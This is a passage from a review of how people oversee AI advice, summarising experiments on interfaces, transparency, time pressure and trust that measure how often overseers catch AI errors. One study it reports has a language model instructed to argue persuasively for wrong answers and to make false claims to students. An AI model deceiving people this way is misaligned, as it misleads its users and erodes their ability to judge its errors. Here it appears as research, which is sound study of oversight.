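The highlights saved time but made people more likely to accept whatever they read. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. At these rates, the overseer would catch about 7 errors with plain text and 5 or 6 with highlights, but would reject only 14 correct answers with highlights, compared with 19 with plain text. Overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%, even though the overseer would miss more errors. Highlights would raise overall accuracy whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. It is uncertain how much highlights reduce error detection, because scores varied widely between students. The experiment measured time but not workload.

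*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested interactive displays that let people play the reasoning back step by step or explore it as a graph. People judged whether the reasoning was right more accurately with these displays than with a plain trace, and those with the graph were better at finding the exact step that was wrong. People took an average of 57.9 seconds per question with the graph and 64.7 with the plain trace, a small difference given a standard deviation of about 41 seconds.

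The two results may differ because the displays help people check different things. Highlights show that the model used the facts in the question, but it can use those facts incorrectly and get the answer wrong. Separating the steps makes each inference easier to check, which is closer to what the drawn route did for the maze.

### Argument maps

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasoning with the same content shown as an argument map, a diagram whose boxes hold short statements and whose lines show which statements support or oppose others. Each of the 204 online participants worked on 15 puzzles. Some had verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, and others had to complete patterns of shapes. For each puzzle, participants answered, studied the AI's reasoning and could then change their answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer for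 five of the puzzles.

| Change with the map instead of text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers followed | −14.4 points | No significant change |
| Wrong AI answers replaced with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Right AI answers rejected | No significant change | +18.6 points |
| Task load rating | +0.53 | +0.94 |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |

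People reported higher load with the map in both kinds of puzzle, but it helped them correct errors only in the verbal ones. This fits cognitive load theory. With verbal puzzles, people could check the logic by following the lines. With visual puzzles, they had to keep the shapes in mind while working out which part of an abstract diagram referred to them. Several asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves.

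An organisation that chose displays by staff satisfaction would have picked text for the verbal puzzles and maps for the visual ones, and its staff would have been worse at correcting errors in both cases.

With verbal puzzles, the benefit appeared only on the hard ones, where people followed wrong reasoning 19.9 points less often. But each person saw just one easy puzzle with wrong reasoning, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect a benefit on easy puzzles. Need for cognition mattered more than it did for loan decisions. With maps, people who scored higher on it showed a larger drop in following wrong reasoning, but also a larger rise in rejecting correct reasoning.

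### Evidence beside each claim

Designers can also give people source material to check an answer against. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether factual claims were true, with no help, with retrieved passages or with an explanation by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was right, they scored 61% without help, 79% with the passages and 87% with the explanation. When it was wrong, they scored 49% without help and 54% with the passages, but those who read the explanation did worse than guessing.

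Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each claim to evidence in the source papers, and flags unsupported claims and points that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked answers to source passages.

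| Average | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| NASA-TLX workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

With PaperTrail, the researchers trusted the model less but kept as much of its text as they did with the ordinary interface. With the ordinary interface, those who trusted the model more changed less of the draft (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no correlation (0.06). A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a measure of what people do.

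Time pressure may explain the gap. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes for each task, and the four source papers were 11 to 16 pages long. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The limit left less time for checking, so participants may have relied on the AI despite their greater doubts about it. Participants also complained of a cluttered screen. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that practice might make the interface easier to use, but a single session could not show this.

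The reliance score is also limited because it measures how many words people added, deleted or replaced, not whether they fixed anything. Someone who found the one false figure in a draft and corrected it would score almost 1, as if they had relied on the AI completely. The experiment therefore shows that people did not rewrite more, but it does not show whether they caught more errors.

### Long and slow answers under a time limit

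PaperTrail's slow responses were also a problem. One participant called them "excruciatingly slow", and Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded some people because the delays had kept them from using the system at all.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, studied answer length and delay in a timed test. Participants had ten minutes to answer eight questions about a software product. They took one test with a standard AI assistant and one with an AI assistant that adapted to their expertise. The adaptive assistant gave novices longer answers with examples and step-by-step instructions, but novices waited longer for them.

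Among the 13 people in the analysis, average mental demand on the NASA-TLX was 5.00 with the standard assistant and 5.31 with the adapted one, and frustration rose from 3.69 to 3.84. The other four scales improved slightly, so the raw average fell from 4.11 to 4.04, which on its own would have hidden the extra mental demand. Li and colleagues attribute the increases to the long answers and the delay, but they did not vary either separately. Differences this small among 13 people could also easily be due to chance.

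Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit. They preferred the longer, adapted ones in 79% to 86% of roughly 14 comparisons, depending on the quality they were rating. Such preferences may not hold for someone with a queue of cases, so Li and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the length. Li and colleagues measured test scores, not whether people noticed the assistant's mistakes.

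### Trace length as a sign of difficulty

The length of a model's reasoning trace might also help an organisation decide which cases need a person's time. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models to choose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, so that the choice depended on other details, people took 31% longer and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer.

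Across types of offensive language, the average length of the model's reasoning trace was closely correlated with average human decision time (0.85 to 0.93). For individual decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, so trace length accounted for 2% to 4% of the variation in people's decision times. Trace length could help a moderation team estimate which kinds of post will take longest, but it would be a poor way to pick out single posts for review.

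People in Davidson's experiment judged the posts without seeing the model's reasoning traces. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that trace length predicts how long a person needs for a review. It proposes using trace length to predict review time on submarines, where a sailor would have to review an AI's reasoning about cyber alerts that arrive faster than anyone can read. Longer traces surely take longer to read, but Davidson did not measure by how much. If harder cases also produce longer traces in advisory systems, overseers will have the most text to read when they most need time to examine the evidence itself.

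Conklin and North are now comparing ordinary chat, chat that shows the model's raw reasoning, and a workspace where people can inspect and revise that reasoning. They plan to measure how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, along with time and workload.

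## Studies of operators in simulators and under time pressure

Drone and power plant operators judge a system's recommendations while also watching maps, gauges and a clock. Human-factors researchers recreate this work in simulators, where they know the right answer to every case and can decide in advance when the system will err. Much of their research concerns transparency, meaning how much of a system's workings the display shows. They have often found that showing more information leaves workload unchanged or lowers it, although argument maps and some other explanations raised it.

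### Choosing a vehicle

A laboratory at the University of Western Australia has run many of these experiments with the same task. On each mission, a person sends one of two unmanned vehicles to search an area. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others can spot them, and percentages on the screen show how much each factor matters. Storms, traffic and other conditions along a vehicle's route change its figures. An automated adviser called the Recommender recommends one vehicle as Plan A, and the person accepts it or chooses the other, Plan B.

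Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 26, but a storm on vehicle 1's route adds 14. The Recommender does not account for the storm and recommends vehicle 1.

| What the person might want to know | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| How much travel time matters | "80%", in a large table row | The same |
| Which vehicle the Recommender thinks is faster | Not shown | Vehicle 1, labelled "better" and outlined in green |
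| How it worked out the travel time | Not shown | A bar marked 20, with no storm symbol above it |

With either display, the map shows the storm, marked +14, on vehicle 1's route. With low transparency, the person has to find the storm, add the 14 minutes and compare the two vehicles. With high transparency, the person can instead notice that the storm on the map has no matching symbol on the graph.

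The displays follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Level 1 of the model covers the system's goals and proposed actions, such as sending vehicle 1. Level 2 adds the system's reasoning, and Level 3 adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

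Low transparency in the vehicle task corresponds roughly to Level 1, and high transparency to all three levels together. Comparing the two therefore cannot separate the effect of showing the reasoning from the effect of showing the expected outcomes. The model also specifies what information to show but not how to present it, so displays at the same level can differ greatly.

### The review of 17 experiments

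In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. About half were military. The results depended partly on the operator's role:

| Operator's role | Experiments | Workload with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
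| Responding to proposals | 6 | No change found | Three found better decisions about when to accept advice, and one found no effect; response times were mixed |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Lower or unchanged, with one exception | Mostly better |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Mixed | Rarely measured |

The overseer of an advisory AI system responds to proposals, so the first row matters most here. It gives some reason to expect better decisions without added workload. Workload increased in only two of the 17 experiments.

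Situation awareness improved in some of the nine studies that measured it and did not change in others. In the only one of the nine that had people respond to proposals, participants did better on a test of what they knew about the situation, but their ratings of their own awareness did not improve.

Van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results because some papers reported few or no statistics. They based their conclusions on counts of findings, which give little indication of how large the effects are. Twelve of the studies used students or other non-experts. The four studies they classed as using experts tested licensed nuclear operators (one study), airline pilots (one) and car drivers (two).

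### More accurate, but no better at catching errors

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports the clearest results for the vehicle task, from an experiment with 131 undergraduates. After training, each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, in an order that varied between students. They had up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and students learned after every mission whether it had been right.

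| Average | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Usability (SUS) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for wrong advice rejected. The averages imply that overall accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.5%, almost entirely because students accepted more of the right advice. Overreliance hardly changed.

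*Sensitivity* is a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, and researchers usually report it with a second measure, *bias*, for how ready people are to agree. If *H* is the share of right advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity goes up when *H* rises, even if *F* stays the same, so a higher *d′* does not necessarily mean that people catch more errors. Here *c* also fell from −0.25 to −0.39, which means that students became readier to agree. If their sensitivity had improved without this shift, the group averages imply that they would have rejected about 77% of the wrong advice instead of 73%.

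The students had also averaged about 83% on 20 practice missions without advice. So with low transparency, the Recommender saved them time but did not make them more accurate. When it was wrong, they did worse than they had alone, although those missions may have been harder than the practice ones.

About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations had the lower label and five had the higher one.

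The labels did not improve any of the outcomes overall, though students used them. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the lower-confidence label and 64% with the higher-confidence one. In total they caught 18 of the 25 errors (72%), about the same as without labels. Students also rejected more right advice when it carried the lower-confidence label, and they found those missions more demanding. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a low-confidence label might prompt students to study the graphs more closely, making high transparency more useful on those missions, but they found no sign of this.

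### When the adviser is more or less reliable

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 120 missions to each of 193 participants, who were students or members of the local community. The Recommender was right 65% of the time for half of the participants and 90% of the time for the other half. No participant knew the exact figure. They compared high transparency with medium transparency, which showed the final score for each vehicle but not how the Recommender had calculated it.

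People made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average with high transparency, compared with 18.0 seconds with medium transparency. High transparency also had lower workload scores on the NASA-TLX (53.0 compared with 57.6) and higher usability scores (64.8 compared with 60.3). Trust depended on reliability but not on transparency.

Higher transparency also helped people use the less reliable Recommender. With the medium-transparency display, participants responded correctly to right recommendations less often when the Recommender was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable. The high-transparency display removed this gap. However, a response to a right recommendation counted as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so some of the gap may come from people who accepted the right plan but misjudged the information.

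When the Recommender was 90% reliable, greater transparency did not help people catch its rare errors. They rejected 65% of its wrong plans with high transparency and 67% with medium transparency. When it was 65% reliable, people with high transparency rejected 76% of its wrong plans. The cost-benefit account predicts that people will check a more reliable system less, and Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people did not examine the graphs as closely. The evidence is weak, because the test of whether reliability mattered more under high transparency was not significant (*p* = 0.12). Each person's score was also imprecise, since at most 12 of the 120 missions in the 90% condition had a wrong plan. Because reliability stayed the same throughout, the experiment does not show whether people would notice the Recommender becoming less reliable.

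*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled the laboratory's six comparisons of low and high transparency. On average, with high transparency, people accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more wrong advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender. The pooled results make the 2024 findings less likely to be a fluke, but all six experiments came from one laboratory and used nearly the same task.

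### Why more information can take no extra effort

Gegoff and colleagues attribute the lower workload to their use of icons and graphs where earlier researchers had used text. The graphs' placement and content probably matter too, because they appear on the screen where people make the choice and show the figures the choice depends on. Someone who has to compare travel times anyway has less work to do when the display does the calculations.

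A later experiment supports only part of this explanation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students no added information, the medium display or the high one. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The table shows averages over both:

| Added information | Seconds per correct decision | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
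|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 51.3 |
| Medium | 19.9 | 59.3 |
| High | 15.7 | 52.9 |

The medium and high displays both showed graphs and relevant figures beside the choice, but students with the medium display took longest and reported the most work. That display showed a final score without the workings, so anyone who wanted to check the score had to redo the calculation. The high display contained more information but made each step easier to check. The drawn and written maze routes differed in a similar way. Information beside the choice therefore seems to save effort only if it also makes checking quicker.

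The 2023 finding that high transparency reduced workload came from a comparison with a display that was itself demanding. In the 2025 experiment, high transparency did not reduce workload compared with no added information. That comparison is slightly biased against the displays, because students who had one also had to judge whether its information was accurate. The 2024 experiment had no such extra task, and its full display reduced workload compared with a nearly empty one, though only by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale.

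Some exceptions in the 17-study review fit the explanation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency in a full nuclear control-room simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, licensed operators found the work less demanding in two of the three experiments, where much of the information appeared next to the plant components it described. In the third, where separate screens showed what a plant-wide automated system was doing, workload did not change and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. But the automation in the third experiment was also more sophisticated, so the separate screens may not have been the cause.

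The two studies with higher workload also differ from the vehicle task. In one, people supervised a robot on a track and had to read additional text. Most of the increase in workload came from the "physical demand" scale of the NASA-TLX, perhaps because people counted reading as physical effort. In the other, people watched an autonomous member of a squad of soldiers. Each look at the display lasted longer when it contained more information, but longer looks may indicate interest rather than strain. People had no decision to make about the squad member, so the information could not save them any work.

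In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues let people check the adviser's recommendations with a calculator, at a small financial cost. More transparency did not improve decisions or change workload, but people checked the advice less often. Workload may have stayed level because people checked less, rather than because the display made checking easier. In the 2024 experiment, students rejected as much wrong advice as before, so reduced checking is a less likely explanation there. Neither experiment tracked where people looked, so researchers still cannot separate the effects of easier checking from those of less checking.

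People also seem reluctant to open a display meant to save them effort. In two experiments with 161 students, Tatasciore and colleagues let the students choose whether to use a high-transparency display for each mission. They chose it on only about 41% of missions, and 33 students never chose it. In the first experiment, students chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. Being able to choose did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time.

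Practice may partly explain this reluctance. In the second of these experiments, students worked through three blocks of 50 missions. Those with the high display were no faster or more accurate than those with the low one in the first block, but they were both faster and more accurate in the last. These comparisons involved different students, fewer than 60 in all, but they suggest that the display becomes useful only once people have learned to read it. A short trial might underestimate the display's benefit, though its effect on checking could still disappear later.

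### Less time per case

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had 25 seconds for some missions and 12 for others. They caught fewer of the automated Recommender's errors when they had 12 seconds, and higher transparency did not make up for the lost time.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate, markings on the cells it had detected and some example images. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made errors of varying size on the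 rest.

With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted a case as automation bias when someone whose unaided estimate was on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or 7%. The AI's advice led someone from the wrong side to the correct one in another 29, so it introduced slightly more errors at this threshold than it corrected.

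The 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right. The share would be higher among only the cases where the person had been right and the AI was wrong. But pathologists' estimates vary a great deal, so some of the 38 person-image pairs might have crossed the threshold without AI. No group judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

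| AI-assisted judgements | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and it could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI is stronger (*p* = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of weight of advice and found that experts in a hurry moved slightly more than halfway towards the AI's estimate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

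Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on the AI to reduce their mental load, but they did not measure workload. They also note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than a countdown on each image. A pathologist with a full tray can spend longer on a difficult specimen and hurry through the next ones, which the countdown did not allow.

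## Experiments that follow people over many decisions

Averages over a whole session, which most of the experiments so far report, cannot show whether people checked the last case as carefully as the first. Some experimenters instead follow the same people from one decision to the next, often changing the AI's reliability along the way. Their results fall into four patterns:

| Pattern | What people do as the session goes on | Feedback it depends on |
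|---|---|---|
| Learning where the AI fails | Follow right advice more and wrong advice less | A verdict on each recommendation, and a cue that separates right advice from wrong |
| Growing acceptance | Follow all advice more | Mostly verdicts that the AI was right |
| Loss of trust after errors | Follow all advice less, at least for a while | An error that people can recognise |
| No change | Follow advice as before | Common without verdicts, or when people must infer the AI's errors from later outcomes |

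Here, a verdict is a message that the AI was right or wrong. At work, overseers more often see an outcome, such as a patient's recovery, which may reveal little about whether any single recommendation was right.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound tool

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an AI getting worse. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians, though the paper describes them all as physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with two visual plots of each recording and an AI's recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its advice worse in each block of ten recordings.

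| Block | Right recommendations | False alarms | Missed abnormal sounds | Participants' accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 | Above 60% |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 | Above 50% |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 58% |

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone rated their confidence in each classification and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the AI. Participants were not told which classifications were correct.

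In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the decide-first group had done before seeing the AI's advice. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and participants followed 42% of them, so their accuracy there was 58%.

Deciding before seeing the advice, which had reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, did not help here. In the last block, the decide-first group was right on 52% of recordings and the group that saw the advice first was right on 65%. The difference between the groups changed significantly from block to block (*p* = 0.037), but they did about equally well over the whole session. Judging from the spread of scores in the last block, the 13-point gap there could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.09). The trial is reasonable evidence that deciding first did not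 protect people from this malfunction, and weak evidence that it made them more vulnerable.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three from each group, mentioned the decline unprompted after the session. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

### What the falling scores can show

Accuracy could have fallen this far without anyone changing how they used the advice. If participants had accepted 84% of right recommendations and rejected 58% of wrong ones throughout, they would have scored 81% in the first block, 74% in the second, 71% in the third and 58% in the last. The fall in accuracy therefore fits the "no change" pattern, in which people keep following advice at the same rate while the advice gets worse, and is not evidence that they became more or less careful.

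All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so they received the worst advice when they were most tired. The last block also paired the sound from one patient with the plots from another. Schlicker and colleagues intended this mismatch as an extra sign of malfunction, but it could have made the recordings harder to classify. The decide-first group allows a partial check, because its members classified the same mismatched recordings unaided before seeing the advice. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly across the blocks, so tiredness and mismatched plots probably do not explain why they did worse after seeing the advice. However, with 24 people and ten recordings per block, the study could have missed a modest fall. The same check is not possible for the group that saw the advice first.

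The trial also had no group whose AI stayed at 90%, so it could not show whether confidence and trust would fall anyway over 40 difficult judgements without verdicts.

Confidence fell by 0.35 points and trust by 0.37 on five-point scales, but Schlicker and colleagues conclude that confidence fell faster. In the decide-first group, confidence in the unaided classifications was significantly lower by the third block, whereas trust was not significantly lower until the fourth. Some of this difference may come from the measurements, because each block had ten confidence ratings and only two trust ratings, so a real fall in trust would take longer to detect.

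If people did lose confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI, the stated accuracy of 96% may explain it. People who decide first can notice how often the AI disagrees with them, even without verdicts. Take a participant who is right on 75% of recordings and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Disagreements would rise from about three in the first block to five in the third and seven or eight in the last. But if the AI really were 96% accurate, it would be right in 89% of disagreements:

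$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.25}{0.96 \times 0.25 + 0.04 \times 0.75} = 0.89$$

Someone who believed the stated figure would therefore take a rising number of disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes, at least for a while.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people engaged with a forcing step when they felt capable of reasoning for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. A malfunctioning AI that makes clinicians doubt their hearing might therefore also weaken the step meant to guard against its errors.

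Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor the system as a whole, for example by tracking shifts in how often it finds a condition. The malfunction in their experiment would have been easy to miss on that measure alone, because the AI flagged six of ten recordings as abnormal in the first block and five of ten in the last, where it was wrong about every recording. Half of the recordings in every block were abnormal.

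### Outcomes that contradict the AI

The participants in the heart-sound study received no feedback on their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians the outcome of every decision, but most still did not correct for the AI's mistake. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

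The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. The drug was moderately effective in the first experiment and ineffective in the second. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works | Drug useless |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
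| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group received an effective drug. No single recovery could show that a label was wrong, so a physician had to compare recovery rates between the two groups among treated patients only.

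That explanation fails for the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or treatment. Vinas and colleagues point instead to an *illusion of causality*, in which people believe that a treatment works because they often see treatment and recovery together. On average, physicians saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, compared with 8 "lowly sensitive" ones. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective, which is consistent with the illusion but does not prove that it caused the result.

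The treatment rates are averages over all 60 patients, so they do not show whether physicians relied on the labels less towards the end. The final ratings show that physicians had not learned enough. The effect may also have little to do with AI, because members of the public made the same mistakes in an earlier experiment by Vinas and colleagues, where the instructions did not attribute the labels to an AI.

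Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. The physicians in their study also had no patient histories to consult. But they did have recovery figures, the only evidence available, and they would have needed a tally by label and treatment to use them well. A screen could easily show this tally, although Vinas and colleagues did not test one.

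### Verdicts after every answer

People learned much faster when they received feedback on each decision and the AI gave a useful cue. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half of the time. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence score meant.

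| The AI's confidence score | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

When the scores were too high, people at first accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers but 92% of its right ones. This is the clearest case of people learning where an AI fails rather than becoming more suspicious of everything.

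People found the reversed scores much harder to learn. In the group that saw them, 44% of people still judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed to learn mostly ended up ignoring the confidence score, whereas successful learners interpreted it in reverse.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is a person's general readiness to believe the AI. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, is how much the score changes that belief. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the person's estimate *v* of the chance that it is right follows from

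$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

After each verdict, the person adjusts both quantities in proportion to the surprise. With *g* = 1 if the AI was right, *g* = 0 if it was wrong, and a learning rate α:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha\,(g-v) \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

People started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. Someone with those values would think that an AI reporting 90% confidence had an 89% chance of being right. If the AI then turned out to be wrong, a learning rate of 0.18 for both quantities would lower the estimate for the next 90% score to about 76%. An error at 50% confidence would reduce baseline trust but teach the person nothing about the score, because ln(0.5/0.5) is zero. (The full model allows different learning rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers.)

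The model matched 75% of individual judgements. It adjusts the estimate after every trial, whereas Biswas and colleagues found that most reported beliefs did not change, perhaps because people do not report small changes.

Few workplaces offer such good conditions for learning. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been correct on 97% of trials, and participants had no opinion of their own to defend. They also saw about 25 errors in 50 trials, whereas an overseer whose tool errs on 2% of cases would need to review about 1,250 cases to see as many.

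*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested the effect of verdicts more directly, by giving them to only some people. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which the experimenters had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer.

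| Students persuaded in the fifth conversation | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their own answer, with verdicts | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their own answer, no verdicts | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of a correct answer, with verdicts | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of a correct answer, no verdicts | 38% | 48% |

Without verdicts, a model that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (38% versus 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). Students had some sense of which arguments were true. Even without verdicts, they resisted false arguments more often than true ones when they were confident in their own answers. But resisting one false argument did not make them warier of the model in later conversations.

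Verdicts also weakened error detection. Students who were sure of a correct answer gave it up 67% of the time if verdicts had confirmed the model's first four answers, compared with 38% if they had received no verdicts. Feedback on an AI that is usually right may therefore make people more likely to accept its rare errors. The table probably overstates how easily an ordinary advisory system would persuade people, because the experimenters told this model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims.

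In most conditions, reliance started high and fell only when people saw errors. In another experiment, reliance on a consistently helpful model did not grow significantly: the model persuaded people in 83% of first conversations and 90% of last ones. Growing acceptance may be hard to observe partly because people accept so much at the start.

### Early errors, late errors and recovery

In Kahr, Rooks and colleagues' *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate AI. Only some participants received human-like explanations. People trusted the accurate AI more. Their stated trust in it grew over the session, and their use of its advice did not decline. Human-like explanations had no overall effect on trust, but increased it when the AI was accurate.

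The growth of trust in the accurate AI suggests that an explanation's style can add to the effect of a good record. If so, a human-like explanation could leave an overseer less prepared when a usually reliable tool fails. However, growing trust does not show that people accepted more of the AI's advice over time.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, varied when an AI made mistakes. They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing the AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

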